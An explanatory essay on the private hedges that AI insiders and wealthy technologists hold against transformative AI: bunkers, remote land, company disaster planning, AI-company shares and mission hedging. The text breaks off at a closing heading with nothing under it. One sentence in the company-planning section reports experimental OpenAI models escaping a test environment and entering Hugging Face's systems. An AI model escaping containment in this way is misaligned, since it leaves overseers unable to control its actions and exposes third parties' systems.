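# How powerful people hedge privately against transformative AI, and what their hedges reveal

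## What is a private hedge against transformative AI?

In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, told colleagues that "we're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can). *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2025) reports that Sutskever expected governments to want the technology so badly that the scientists behind it would need protection. Its source for the remark is Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, which relies on people who were present.

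A private hedge is something a person acquires that limits their own loss if a feared event happens but doesn't make the event less likely. A bunker is an obvious example. Remote land, gold and shares in an AI company can be hedges too, depending on what the owner fears. Some of the people who build, fund or run advanced AI own such things. What do their hedges reveal about what they expect AI to do, and does private protection give them less reason to support shared safety measures, meaning spending, law or restraint that makes a disaster less likely or less harmful for everyone? The second question matters more here than for most rich people's purchases because some of these owners help decide how carefully companies build AI.

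### Which AI, and whose hedges

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The term comes from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, where Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out a rough definition close to this one and then a more detailed one. Under the detailed version an AI system is transformative if it meets any of these conditions:

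- It could do everything human scientists do in developing some other technology, and that technology goes on to drive a transition on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution.
- It could do, unaided and for about what it costs to employ people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or more than half of all wages.
- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

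Transformative AI doesn't have to think like a person. Karnofsky wanted a term that was mostly less restrictive than AGI, so that a system with superhuman ability in a few important fields could count even if it lacked many ordinary human skills. OpenAI's definition of AGI, quoted in Australian Book Review's *AI will kill us/save us* (2025), refers to "highly autonomous systems" that outperform people. It therefore concerns what a system can do, whereas transformative AI is defined by its effect on the world.

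The bar for transformative AI is very high. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser complains that most people who encounter the definition picture something like the "fourth industrial revolution" of business conferences, which usually denotes a far smaller change. In his charts of six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, the shift that followed the industrial revolution is much larger than anything visible around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. So AI could remake several professions and make its investors very rich without being transformative in this sense. Someone who expects only that much has good reason to buy technology shares but little reason to buy a shelter.

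An insider is someone whose work or investment gives them access to unpublished knowledge of what leading AI companies are building. A chief scientist is an insider, and so is an investor whom a company briefs on unreleased models. A billionaire who follows AI in the newspapers is not an insider, so that person's bunker is evidence about what worried billionaires do, not about what the companies know. Inside knowledge also becomes outdated, so a researcher who left a company three years ago may know little about its current work.

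Hard assets and lab stakes come up repeatedly as hedges. A hard asset is a physical store of value, such as land, gold or buildings. A lab stake consists of shares, options or a fund holding whose value depends on a company that develops advanced AI. The two can protect against quite different risks, and one person may well hold both.

### Shrinking the loss and lowering the chance

The idea of a private hedge rests on a distinction that the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker drew in 1972. They used "self-insurance" for effort that reduces the size of a loss and "self-protection" for effort that reduces its probability. Lohse, Robledo and Schmidt (2010), in *Self-Insurance and Self-Protection as Public Goods*, illustrate it with a homeowner who worries about burglars: an alarm makes a burglary less likely, while a safe limits what a burglar can take. The vocabulary is still standard,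 and Courbage, Peter and colleagues (2025), in *Prevention and Precaution*, group the two together as "prevention". (In business, "self-insurance" often means something narrower, a firm that sets money aside to cover its own losses instead of buying a policy.)

A house fire illustrates the difference between reducing a loss and reducing its probability. Suppose a household has $400,000 in all, and there is a 1% chance of a fire that would destroy $200,000 of it, including $100,000 of valuables kept at home. The household could spend $500 on either a fireproof safe that would preserve the valuables or new wiring that would halve the chance of a fire. The figures are invented, but researchers who built on Ehrlich and Becker's work use the same structure.

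| What the household does | Wealth if no fire | Wealth after a fire | Chance of fire | Average loss to fire |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | $400,000 | $200,000 | 1% | $2,000 |
| Buys the safe (self-insurance) | $399,500 | $299,500 | 1% | $1,000 |
| Replaces the wiring (self-protection) | $399,500 | $199,500 | 0.5% | $1,000 |

The two purchases do equally well on average but leave the household in very different positions. With the safe, a fire costs $100,000 instead of $200,000, so the household has less at stake in whether one breaks out. With the new wiring, a fire still costs $200,000, and if the house burns down anyway, the household is slightly worse off than if it had done nothing, because it has also paid the electrician. Lohse and colleagues make the general point that self-insurance, like an insurance policy, moves wealth from the good outcome to the bad one, while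 self-protection does not.

People who dislike risk more will buy more self-insurance. They will not necessarily buy more self-protection, because it costs money whether or not the loss happens and so makes the worst outcome slightly worse. Lohse and colleagues prove the first result for goods that a whole group shares, and attribute the second, for individuals, to 1985 work by Georges Dionne and Louis Eeckhoudt. So someone may keep a safe in the cellar because they expect a fire, or only because they dislike risk.

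A private hedge against AI is self-insurance. A remote house with its own water supply makes a power outage easier on the people inside, but it doesn't reduce the chance that an AI-assisted attack takes down the grid. Shared safety measures usually do aim to reduce the chance of harm. For example, a law requiring companies to test models for dangerous abilities before release is meant to make such an attack less likely.

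The match is not exact, because communities can also self-insure. A fire brigade mostly limits the damage from fires that have already started, and it does so for the whole town. The AI equivalents would include a sturdier public power grid or a national stock of vaccines. These are also shared safety measures because, unlike a private bunker, they benefit the public.

The scheme also has a gap, because nobody can lower the chance of an AI catastrophe for themselves alone, as a homeowner can with a house fire. Lohse and colleagues separate risks that strike people independently, such as burglary, from risks that strike everyone together, such as a dam breaking on an island. AI disasters are mostly of the second kind, and anyone who pays to strengthen the dam also protects the neighbours. Muermann and Kunreuther (2008), in *Self-Protection and Insurance with Interdependencies*, model people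 whose risks can spread to one another, as a fire can in a block of flats. They find that people who cannot coordinate spend too little on self-protection, since part of the benefit goes to others. Shared AI safety is therefore likely to be underfunded even before anyone hedges privately.

Real measures do not always fit neatly into one category. *Self-Protection and Self-Insurance for General Risk Models via a BSDE Approach* (Ceci and Cretarola, 2025) lists smoke detectors under self-protection and pairs them with fire-resistant construction, which limits damage. But a smoke detector stops a small fire from becoming serious, not from starting, so it counts as self-protection only if "the event" means a serious fire. *Strategic Risk Reduction* (Chong, 2026) cites a strand of research on activities that reduce frequency and severity at once.

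The clearest way to define a private hedge against AI is to treat the feared event as one that happens to society as a whole. By this definition, an isolated house is a private hedge against a pandemic because it doesn't change the chance of the pandemic, even though lowering its owner's chance of infection sounds like self-protection. Stakes in AI labs are harder to classify, because an investor who buys newly issued shares gives the company money to build AI faster and may bring the feared event very slightly closer.

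### Terms for the two questions

The safe costs $500 and would save $100,000 in a fire, so it pays for itself on average if the chance of a fire is above 0.5%. That 0.5% is the safe's threshold probability, the lowest probability of the feared event at which buying a hedge makes sense for its owner. A risk-averse owner would have a lower threshold, but if that owner were very rich, the threshold would be closer to 0.5%, because neither sum would matter much to them.

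Owning a safe is evidence of worry about fire only to the extent that worried people buy safes more often than other people do. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the rate at which people who hold a belief take an action by the rate among people who do not hold it. If 30 in 100 people who expect upheaval buy a rural retreat, and 10 in 100 of those who do not expect it also buy one, the ratio is 3. If both groups buy at the same rate, the ratio is 1, and a purchase is no evidence of whether the buyer expects upheaval.

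Crowding out happens when private protection leads its owner to contribute less to shared protection. Ehrlich and Becker raised a similar worry about ordinary insurance in a paper quoted by Healthcare Economist, a health economics website. They expected that where insurers cannot see how careful their customers are, a policy would usually discourage self-protection, because it narrows the gap between incomes in good and bad outcomes. The safe narrows the same gap. Whether a bunker narrows it much depends on how much of its owner's life it could preserve.

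### Four futures

AI could upend society in ways that have little in common, and a purchase that helps in one future may be worthless in another. Four futures are enough to distinguish the main cases.

| Future | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disruption | AI helps cause a severe but survivable breakdown, such as a long infrastructure outage, a pandemic, unrest or war | Attackers use AI to shut down a region's electricity for six weeks |
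| Displacement | AI makes the economy much richer while most people's labour loses its value | AI does accounting, driving and programming for less than a living wage, and profits soar |
| Extinction or takeover | AI kills humanity or permanently removes it from control | AI systems that nobody can switch off take over armies and factories and keep them |
| No transformation | AI stays below the scale of the industrial revolution | AI becomes as ordinary and useful as the web, and most people still live on wages |

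Karnofsky's detailed definition includes capabilities that could lead to two of these outcomes, though neither follows automatically. AI that can do most paid work would make displacement technically possible, and autonomous weapons are one route to disruption. Displacement could be comfortable or brutal for people without capital, depending on whether governments tax the gains and share them out.

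The futures can also come in sequence. A war over control of AI might be followed by a peaceful, very rich period in which few people can sell their labour, and a person who prepared only for the war would then be badly placed. The table omits a happier possibility, in which ordinary people's work keeps its value and society keeps functioning, because nobody needs a hedge against it.

The possible outcomes have to include no transformation, because that is where the cost of a hedge is clearest. Someone who buys a shelter and never needs it has lost the price of the shelter, but that doesn't prove the purchase was a mistake, any more than a year without a fire proves that a fireproof safe was a waste.

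### Purchases that look like hedges

The same asset can be a hedge or an investment made for profit. One person might buy shares in an AI company because they look cheap and seem likely to rise. Another might buy them out of fear that AI will make their own skills worthless. The second buyer wants the shares to pay out if that happens and might accept a poor average return, just as people accept that fire insurance costs more than it pays back on average. Both purchases would look the same on a brokerage statement. Many employees of AI labs hold stakes in them simply because the labs pay them partly in shares.

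A holiday property is easy to mistake for a survival retreat, because rich families on holiday and survivalists look for much the same qualities, such as few neighbours, clean water and a location far from any city. Ordinary emergency preparation has nothing to do with AI. A household that keeps bottled water, torches and two weeks of tinned food is preparing for storms and power cuts, even though the same supplies would help in the first days of an outage caused by AI.

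One useful test is whether the person would have bought the same thing, in the same place and at the same price, if they believed the feared event could not happen. If so, the purchase is not a hedge that reveals a belief, although it may still protect its owner. Outsiders will find the test hard to apply because it depends on the owner's motive, which the owner may have reasons to misrepresent. Owners might understate their fear because a bunker can be embarrassing, or exaggerate it because a bunker can advertise the power of their technology.

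A purchase is often only partly a hedge, because it can serve several purposes at once. Someone who owns a farm on a remote coast, with solar panels and a deep well, may spend every summer there, expect the land to gain value, want the panels for winter storms, and also like having somewhere to go if AI leads to a war. All four motives can be sincere, and the last may account for very little of the price. Features that are useful only in a refuge, such as a blast door, are more informative than the farm as a whole.

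## What shelters, land and stockpiles have AI insiders acquired?

Outsiders know about AI insiders' shelters from planning papers, interviews with the owners, and colleagues who talked to reporters. Planning applications show what someone meant to build but rarely why. Owners may explain why in interviews, but they choose what to disclose. Colleagues can describe what an owner would rather hide, but by the time a third or fourth outlet has retold their story, "talked about buying land" may have become "is buying land". So it helps to ask separately whether the shelter or land purchase is real and whether the owner gave AI as the reason for it.

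### Sam Altman

For a decade, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has talked publicly about his preparations. The best-known account is a profile in the New Yorker's issue of 10 October 2016, which SFist (2016) covered at the time. Altman then ran Y Combinator, a start-up investor, and co-chaired OpenAI, which was less than a year old. Harrison Dupré (2025), in *Numerous Billionaires Preparing for End of Society*, quotes his inventory: guns, gold, potassium iodide, antibiotics, batteries, water, Israeli military gas masks and "a big patch of land in Big Sur I can fly to".

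These supplies suit several kinds of emergency. Potassium iodide keeps the thyroid from absorbing radioactive iodine after a nuclear explosion or reactor accident. Antibiotics would help in an outbreak of bacterial disease, and gold might still buy things if banks failed. In the same conversation, Altman said that when his friends drank, they talked about how the world might end, and he listed a lethal synthetic virus, AI that attacks people, and nuclear war over scarce resources. So AI was one of the dangers on his mind, but nothing in the stockpile was specific to it. Harrison Dupré describes the supplies as something Altman can turn to in "AI-inflicted armageddon", but that phrase is the journalist's own, and the quotation behind it was nine years old by then.

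At a Wall Street Journal conference in October 2023, Altman said that he had "structures" but not a bunker, and that none of it would help if AGI went wrong. If he meant that, the structures aren't a hedge against extinction or AI takeover.

Altman returned to the subject in July 2025 on the comedian Theo Von's podcast. According to Ammon News' *OpenAI CEO reveals his safety plan amid ‘people dropping bombs again'*, he told Von that he had "underground concrete, heavy reinforcement basements", though again not "something I would call a bunker". The danger he had in mind was war, even though much of the interview was about AI. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Sam Altman reveals his fears for humanity*, describes him telling Von that AI is changing the nature of work irreversibly and that nobody knows what happens next.

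The newest statement is Altman's, from an interview that Vanity Fair published in October 2026. Antipov (2026) summarises the interview for a Russian computer-security news site in *Конец света по подписке. Бесплатная версия доступна всем, премиальная — миллиардерам*. According to this summary, Altman confirmed that his ranch can run without outside utilities and admitted to a survivalist outlook. He attributed his caution partly to the Covid-19 pandemic and denied stories that he owns a bunker with an arsenal on its walls.

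This is probably the ranch in northern California that, according to Munis's *Sam Altman says his highly disciplined daily routine has ‘fallen to crap’*, was bought for $15.7 million during the pandemic. Altman spends weekends there with his husband and son, hiking where there is no mobile phone service, and the land produces wine grapes and cattle. A rich family could want all of that without planning for a catastrophe. The independent utilities look more like a hedge, but remote farms often have their own water and power.

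Altman also has a newer, more personal reason to want somewhere secure. Munis reports an alleged firebombing of his house in San Francisco in April 2026. The suspect, a man aged 20, allegedly also threatened to set fire to an OpenAI office. Altman had already bought the ranch, so the attack can't explain the purchase, but it could explain any security he adds now. The alleged attacker was angry at the AI industry, so the danger arose from AI even though no AI system had misbehaved.

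### Ilya Sutskever

Unlike Altman with his ranch, Sutskever gave AGI as the reason for his bunker, but there is no sign that anyone built it. Huxiu's *一边造AI，一边挖地堡，硅谷精英们在怕什么* (2026), a Chinese commentary, places his remark at a meeting with new researchers in the summer of 2023 and treats the bunker only as a proposal. He assured the researchers that using it would be optional.

The evidence that Sutskever said it is fairly good, because Hao's book draws on interviews with about 90 current and former OpenAI employees. Hetzner and Ivanova of Fortune asked him and OpenAI for comment outside working hours and got no answer.

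The danger he named, that governments would want AGI for themselves, falls under the disruption category. The bunker would have been an odd private hedge, because it was meant to protect a whole research team and the company would presumably have paid for it.

It's hard to know how literally Sutskever meant this. One researcher who was there told Hao that he belonged to a group who believe that building AGI "will bring about a rapture". Someone with that belief could propose a bunker in earnest. But telling new recruits that they will need a bunker also tells them that their work is momentous, and a listener could have taken the line about optional entry as a joke. The remark is better evidence that Sutskever expected AGI to be dangerous to own than that he was about to build a bunker.

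### Mark Zuckerberg

Mark Zuckerberg's shelter on the Hawaiian island of Kauai is the best documented of these cases. Zuckerberg runs Meta, which develops advanced AI models. In 2023 WIRED magazine obtained planning documents for his estate, which include an underground shelter of about 5,000 square feet (465 square metres). According to Huxiu, the shelter has an escape exit and a passage connecting it to the houses. *THE BUNKER CLASS* (Stacy, 2026), a hostile essay on a personal blog, repeats further details from WIRED: the shelter has its own energy and food supplies, and its door is metal filled with concrete.

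A wine cellar or a games room wouldn't need those features. But the same plans include two mansions with a combined 57,000 square feet of floor space, at least 30 bedrooms, and 11 treehouses joined by rope bridges. The shelter has less than a tenth of the mansions' floor area. Huxiu puts the cost of the project at more than $270 million including land, and Antipov puts it above $300 million after Zuckerberg bought neighbouring plots and expanded the holding to more than 2,300 acres. Neither source gives a separate cost for the shelter, so calling the project a $270 million bunker overstates what the shelter cost.

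In a Bloomberg interview cited by Harrison Dupré, Zuckerberg called it a "little shelter" and rejected the idea that it was a doomsday bunker. According to Antipov, he has also described the underground rooms as ordinary utility space and a refuge. He hasn't tied them to AI. Hurricanes strike Kauai, so a family there has good reason to want a strong room, though 5,000 square feet with an escape exit is a lot for a storm shelter.

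Stacy emphasises the secrecy around the site, where workers signed strict nondisclosure agreements and could lose their jobs for mentioning the project on social media. Such secrecy would make as much sense for a holiday home as for a bunker, since the owner is one of the most recognisable people in the world and has children.

### Peter Thiel

Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, was among OpenAI's original backers. He became a New Zealand citizen in 2011, as Antipov notes, though the public didn't learn of it until 2017. Huxiu reports that he bought 193 hectares on the South Island in 2015. In 2022 the authorities there refused him permission to build a lodge partly concealed in a hillside.

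The date of Thiel's citizenship limits what it can show about AI. He became a citizen before AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that Hetzner and Ivanova describe as the field's Big Bang, and four years before OpenAI was founded. People had long feared AI, so he may have had it in mind, but he can't have been acting on inside knowledge of systems like today's.

Harrison Dupré writes that Thiel "intends to flee" to New Zealand if society collapses, but this claim doesn't clearly come from Thiel. The 2016 New Yorker profile of Altman describes a backup plan for a pandemic in which Altman would fly with Thiel to Thiel's house in New Zealand. That is a friend's account of a plan for one emergency, with no mention of AI. The slow pace of the project also suggests that Thiel wasn't acting on an urgent fear. Eleven years after becoming a citizen, he was still applying for permission to build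 the lodge. Someone who expected collapse within a few years would more likely have bought a finished building and stocked it.

Antipov also reports that Thiel bought a mansion in Buenos Aires in 2026, and interprets the purchase as part of a search for refuge in the Southern Hemisphere. A large house in a capital city would offer poor protection against unrest or an infrastructure outage, because the owner would depend on the same power lines and food deliveries as millions of neighbours. It would make more sense as a refuge from nuclear war in the north or trouble confined to the United States, though Thiel may simply have wanted a house in Buenos Aires.

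### Anthropic employees and remote land

In late September 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that some people at Anthropic had considered remote land as a refuge from an AI disaster. The story matters more than most others because it concerns people with current inside knowledge who explicitly feared AI, but it spread through retellings that differ on what the employees did.

The Korea Daily's *AI developers resigning* (2026) reports that some employees are "scouting remote properties". The headline claim that tech workers "buy bunkers" is not supported by the text, which mentions no purchase. Huxiu reports that some early employees considered land in remote parts of the United States so that they could leave quickly if AI went wrong. Vesti.az's *В Anthropic обсуждали убежище на случай ИИ-катастрофы* reports that employees seriously discussed buying land in Anthropic's early days but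 that no purchase followed.

Some of the disagreement may come from the word "early", which could describe the employees or when they considered land. Early employees who are considering land now would be reacting to models the public hasn't seen, whereas employees who considered it early on would have been talking several years ago, when Anthropic was small and its models were far weaker.

The most extreme version of this story is DoNews' *Anthropic员工秘密筹划AI失控避难预案* (2026), a short item with a notice that an AI model wrote it. It claims that several early Anthropic employees are secretly planning to buy land and build hidden refuges, and that Anthropic replied that its staff of more than 3,500 hold varied views. Because the item is machine-written, it is no basis for believing either claim.

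The retellings agree only that some Anthropic employees discussed buying remote land because they feared an AI catastrophe. None identifies a buyer or a plot. There is better evidence of the fear. The Korea Daily quotes Jacob Coxon, a developer who left the company, as writing that people building AI believe it could kill everyone before the end of the decade. That belief doesn't show that any of them bought land.

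### Nauru, Starbase and an Andean ranch

The largest shelter proposal connected with AI money was to buy Nauru, a Pacific island state, and build bunkers there. According to The Korea Daily, bankruptcy court filings from 2023 revealed that foundations linked to the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder Sam Bankman-Fried put $500 million into Anthropic, had discussed the plan as preparation for an event that killed between 50% and 99.99% of humanity. Nothing came of it. Many kinds of disaster could fall within that range, and the newspaper's account doesn't single out AI as the cause. The filings are solid evidence that someone proposed the idea, but not of how seriously anyone with authority over the money took it.

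Starbase, Texas, also appears in lists of billionaire refuges, but with less justification. The area around SpaceX's launch site became a town in May 2025, after residents voted 212 to 6 in favour. Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, counts as an insider because he also founded the AI company xAI. But Antipov, who includes Starbase in a survey of such refuges, concedes there is no confirmation that Musk created it to survive a catastrophe, and SpaceX has obvious reasons to want a friendly local government.

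The other is a 32,000-hectare ranch in the Andean foothills of Argentina, which the entrepreneur Martín Varsavsky and five other investors bought in December 2023. By August 2026 it had houses, geodesic domes and solar power stations. The ranch is an example of what some wealthy technologists like to own, but it is very weak evidence of what AI companies know, because Varsavsky made his name in telecoms, not AI.

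### Reid Hoffman's estimate

A few famous cases can't show how common this behaviour is. Writers who want a number usually cite Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn who has invested widely in technology companies. In a 2017 interview with The New Yorker, he guessed that "fifty-plus percent" of Silicon Valley billionaires had some "apocalypse insurance" in the form of a hideaway.

That figure is one man's impression, not the result of a survey, and Huxiu describes it as covering billionaires he knows. That group is small, and most of its members don't build AI. The estimate also leaves out most people who do build AI, because they aren't billionaires. It predates ChatGPT by five years and concerned catastrophe in general.

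Hoffman's idea of insurance was also loose. Stacy quotes him comparing the decision to buying a vacation home, which suggests that a vacation home stocked with food might count. By that standard, "fifty-plus percent" may not be surprising, since many billionaires own a second house somewhere quiet.

His description of how people discuss the subject is another reason for caution. In the same interview, he said that mentioning a house in New Zealand is a kind of "wink, wink", and that after this "Masonic handshake" people start recommending brokers who sell old missile silos. If preppers confide mainly in other preppers, anyone they confide in will hear about many hideaways but hear little from people who never considered buying one.

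Huxiu retells one of the New Yorker investigation's detailed examples, in which Antonio García Martínez, a former Facebook product manager, bought woodland on an island and equipped it with generators, solar panels and ammunition. This was clearly a private hedge, but he was neither a billionaire nor an AI insider, so he falls outside both Hoffman's estimate and the group this section covers.

Shelter builders and the brokers Hoffman joked about have order books, but they profit when customers believe that everyone else is buying, and their clients' desire for privacy makes their claims hard to check. Stacy calls shelter-building an "accelerating industry", but a list of celebrity estates can't show change over time. Even accurate order books would not separate buyers who fear AI from those who fear burglars, hurricanes or nuclear war.

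Immigration statistics have the advantage of not being compiled to market bunkers. They can show how many rich foreigners obtain residence in a remote country, but not how many of them work in AI or why they came. Thiel would appear in such data as one new citizen in 2011. To learn whether AI insiders are unusually likely to own a refuge, researchers would have to start from a list of people at AI companies, establish what share of them own one, and compare that with the share among similarly rich people in other industries.

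### Companies that rehearse for "the day after"

AI companies themselves also prepare for disaster. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reported for Axios on 9 October that senior executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were working through what would happen after a catastrophe involving AI. In the passages quoted in Political Wire's *AI Companies Plot ‘Day After’ Scenarios for Public Revolt* (2026), they expect a large event, "most likely a cyberattack", that cuts off financial services, internet connections or even power and water. According to the extract in Slashdot's *AI Execs Game Out 'Political Revolt' after a Catastrophic AI Event* (2026), they worry that this would turn an already wary public further against the technology and the people who lead it.

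According to Antipov's summary of the Axios report, some people in the industry think a major incident could come within six to twelve months. The companies are discussing how to divide responsibility, deal with Congress and answer demands that they stop developing the most powerful models. OpenAI responded that preparing for an emergency doesn't mean regarding it as inevitable.

That is a fair point, since large companies routinely rehearse events they think unlikely. These companies also had a recent incident to learn from. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

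Nobody acquires a shelter, a farm or a stockpile through the rehearsals, so they aren't private hedges. They resemble hedges in that a plan for handling Congress after a blackout limits the company's losses without making the blackout less likely. A commentator at Political Wire predicts that even this won't work and that the government would break the companies up.

The Axios report is in some ways better evidence of what insiders expect than the estates are. It covers several companies, identifies the kind of disaster insiders fear and, for at least some of them, gives a date. The disaster is clearly disruption, not extinction or takeover. An executive who expected six weeks without mains water would have an obvious use for a house with its own well, but a company planning exercise is not evidence that any particular executive has one.

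### How strong is each case?

The best-documented cases have the weakest connection to AI. Planning papers and official decisions show what Zuckerberg and Thiel bought or tried to build, but neither man has given AI as the reason. Sutskever and the Anthropic employees were thinking about AI, but there is no evidence that they acquired anything. Altman comes closest to having both an acquisition and a stated concern about AI. He says he owns supplies and included AI in a list of his fears, although he has since connected his buildings with war and pandemics.

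In the table, "documented" means official papers or decisions support the case, and "second-hand" means the account relies on other people's recollections or retells someone else's reporting. "Only proposed" means nobody is known to have completed the purchase or construction. A case can have more than one grade.

| Case | Date | Grade | Was AI a stated reason? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Altman: weapons, gold, medical supplies and land | 2016 | Stated by the owner | Partly; he mentioned AI alongside a synthetic virus and nuclear war |
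| Altman: "structures" and reinforced basements | 2023 and 2025 | Stated by the owner | No; he mentioned war, and said they would not help if AGI went wrong |
| Altman: self-sufficient ranch | Bought during the pandemic; interview in 2026 | Stated by the owner, but second-hand | No; he mentioned Covid-19 |
| Sutskever: bunker for OpenAI's scientists | 2023 | Only proposed; second-hand | Yes; he expected governments to want AGI |
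| Zuckerberg: underground shelter on Kauai | Plans reported in 2023 | Documented | No |
| Thiel: New Zealand citizenship and land | 2011 and 2015 | Documented | No |
| Thiel: New Zealand lodge | Refused in 2022 | Documented; only proposed | No |
| Thiel: house in Buenos Aires | 2026 | Second-hand | No |
| Anthropic employees: remote land in the United States | Reported in 2026 | Only proposed; second-hand | Yes |
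| FTX-linked foundations: bunkers on Nauru | Revealed in 2023 | Documented; only proposed | No; the plan was for any event that killed at least half of humanity |

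## Who holds AI stakes or hard assets as insurance?

A shelter is little use to someone who loses their livelihood while society keeps functioning. The obvious hedge against that loss is to own part of whatever replaces their labour, and many insiders already do. When Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange in November 2026, its roughly 5,300 employees held a reported $232 billion of its equity, according to Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*. That averages about $44 million each, though the split is surely very uneven. It's much harder to find anyone who says they hold such a stake as insurance.

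### How a lab stake can insure its holder

Shares in AI companies can work as insurance against losing wages to AI. Suppose a translator earns $60,000 a year and has $50,000 in savings invested in these shares. If AI takes over translation and most other office work, the salary disappears, but the companies that sell the AI may become enormously profitable. If their shares rise tenfold, the savings would be worth $500,000, more than eight years' pay. If AI stalls instead, the shares might lose most of their value, but the translator would still have a job.

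People proposed hedges of this kind long before the AI boom. The economist Brigitte Roth Tran, whose work introduced the idea of mission hedging, cites a 2006 suggestion by Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz that individuals use political prediction markets to hedge their risk of unemployment. For example, a worker in an arms factory could bet on the candidate who wants to close the factory. More recently, the economist Andrew Chen has modelled AI shares as a hedge for households whose incomes AI threatens.

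In an ordinary recession, share prices fall around the time people lose their jobs, so shares are bad insurance against unemployment. Roth Tran (2017), in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?*, notes that a foundation that pays for job training might therefore prefer investments that move little with the market. If AI displaced workers, the pattern would reverse, because profits would rise as employers stopped needing them. Someone who buys AI shares as insurance is counting on that reversal, and on having picked companies that keep the profits.

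A lab stake is worse insurance for a lab employee than for the translator. The employee relies on one company for both salary and savings, and both suffer if that company loses to its rivals. The stake does insure researchers against the lab succeeding so completely that it no longer needs them, but many are too rich to need that insurance. A tenth of the average Anthropic holding, invested at 4%, would yield about $175,000 a year. Personal insurance is therefore a more plausible motive for recent recruits with small grants, or for people outside the industry, than for the early employees whose stakes attract the most attention.

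### Three reasons to own the same shares

A third motive for owning AI shares, besides profit and personal insurance, is mission hedging. Donors who do this hold assets that pay most when the problem they fight gets worse, so they have more to give when giving matters most.

Profit and hedging are easy to confuse in conversation as motives for holding AI stakes, especially among people who think AI will advance faster than market prices imply. That belief alone is a reason to invest for profit. It is a reason to hedge only if the holder would also value the money more in a world where AI advances quickly.

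A portfolio is sometimes a clue to whether its owner wants insurance or profit. A person who wants insurance should spread money across many AI companies, since they could predict displacement correctly and still own the wrong lab. They should also avoid borrowing, because a lender can force a sale long before the feared event. A profit-seeker may also do either, but has more reason to concentrate and borrow. A mission hedger's portfolio could look like either one, and only their later donations would distinguish them.

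### How mission hedging works

Roth Tran developed mission hedging for charitable endowments. Endowments usually either refuse to own companies whose business they oppose or ignore the issue and invest for the best return. Roth Tran proposed that some should instead own more of those companies than an ordinary investor would. For example, a foundation that fights lung cancer could hold extra tobacco shares. If smoking rises, the shares do well and the foundation has more money to deal with the additional harm.

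In *A generalized strategy of mission hedging*, Hauke Hillebrandt extends the idea beyond foundations and considers AI safety one of its most promising uses. For example, a donor might have $10 million to spend on AI safety and think fast and slow AI progress equally likely. If progress is fast, the danger is greater and each $1 million prevents three units of harm, compared with one if progress is slow. The donor can choose an ordinary fund that will be worth $10 million either way, or AI shares that will be worth $15 million after fast progress and $5 million after slow progress.

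| | Fast progress | Slow progress | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary fund: money available | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Ordinary fund: harm prevented | 30 units | 10 units | 20 units |
| AI shares: money available | $15 million | $5 million | $10 million |
| AI shares: harm prevented | 45 units | 5 units | 25 units |

The AI shares earn no more on average, but the donor prevents a quarter more harm because the shares are worth the most when each dollar prevents the most harm. The donor could even accept a lower average return. If the shares ended at either $12 million or $4 million, an average of $8 million, the donor would still prevent 20 units of harm on average, the same as with the ordinary fund.

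Roth Tran's model gives the general rule. When a donor moves money from an ordinary asset into the objectionable company, the change in expected good per unit of portfolio weight moved is

*a* × Cov(*u*, *r*₁ − *r*₂) + *a* × E[*u*] × E[*r*₁ − *r*₂]

*a* is the size of the endowment, *u* is the good that one more dollar would do, *r*₁ is the return on the objectionable company, *r*₂ is the return on the ordinary asset, and E is the average over possible outcomes. Cov, the covariance, is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. In the example, the average returns are equal, so the second term is zero. The covariance is half a unit per $1 million, so multiplying by $10 million gives the extra five units.

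The argument depends on *u* being higher when the problem is worse. Roth Tran gives two reasons it might be. The damage may accelerate, as when destroying the last patch of a forest habitat does far more harm than destroying the first. Or a charity may solve a fixed proportion of a problem. For example, an advertising campaign that persuades 1% of smokers to quit helps more people when more people smoke.

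AI safety may not meet the condition. A reader of Hillebrandt's essay objected that growth in an industry can make a problem both bigger and harder to influence, so that each dollar achieves less. Other money may also arrive as the danger becomes obvious. If *u* were one unit per $1 million after fast progress and three after slow progress, holding the AI shares in the example would prevent 15 units of harm on average, compared with 20 without the hedge.

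The shares might also fall when the danger rises. The same reader suggested that a scandal could both embarrass AI developers and foreshadow worse problems. Hillebrandt replied that scandals unrelated to what AI can do would probably have little effect on the industry's shares, and pointed out that fatal accidents had not put investors off self-driving cars. But he accepted that "you can't short the apocalypse", since nobody collects on a bet that humanity will die out. He also accepted that a very sudden jump in AI ability could leave donors no time to spend their gains.

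*Philanthropists probably shouldn't mission hedge AI progress*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, tests the strategy under a range of assumptions. Under most of them, putting a little more money into the hedge looked worse than putting it into a well-diversified portfolio bought partly with borrowed money. Many AI safety donors already have wealth that rises and falls with AI shares, which is another reason for the next donor not to add to that exposure.

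Roth Tran told the American Economic Association that the idea is "a specific strategy for specific foundations". A university with broad aims, for example, has no single problem to hedge.

The donor's investment may also help fund the harm. Roth Tran's basic model assumes that the investment doesn't change the amount of harmful activity, though the paper later relaxes this assumption. Buying existing shares from another investor gives the company no money, but heavy buying can make it cheaper for the company to raise funds later. Buying newly issued shares in a private lab gives the lab money directly.

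### Who has stated which motive?

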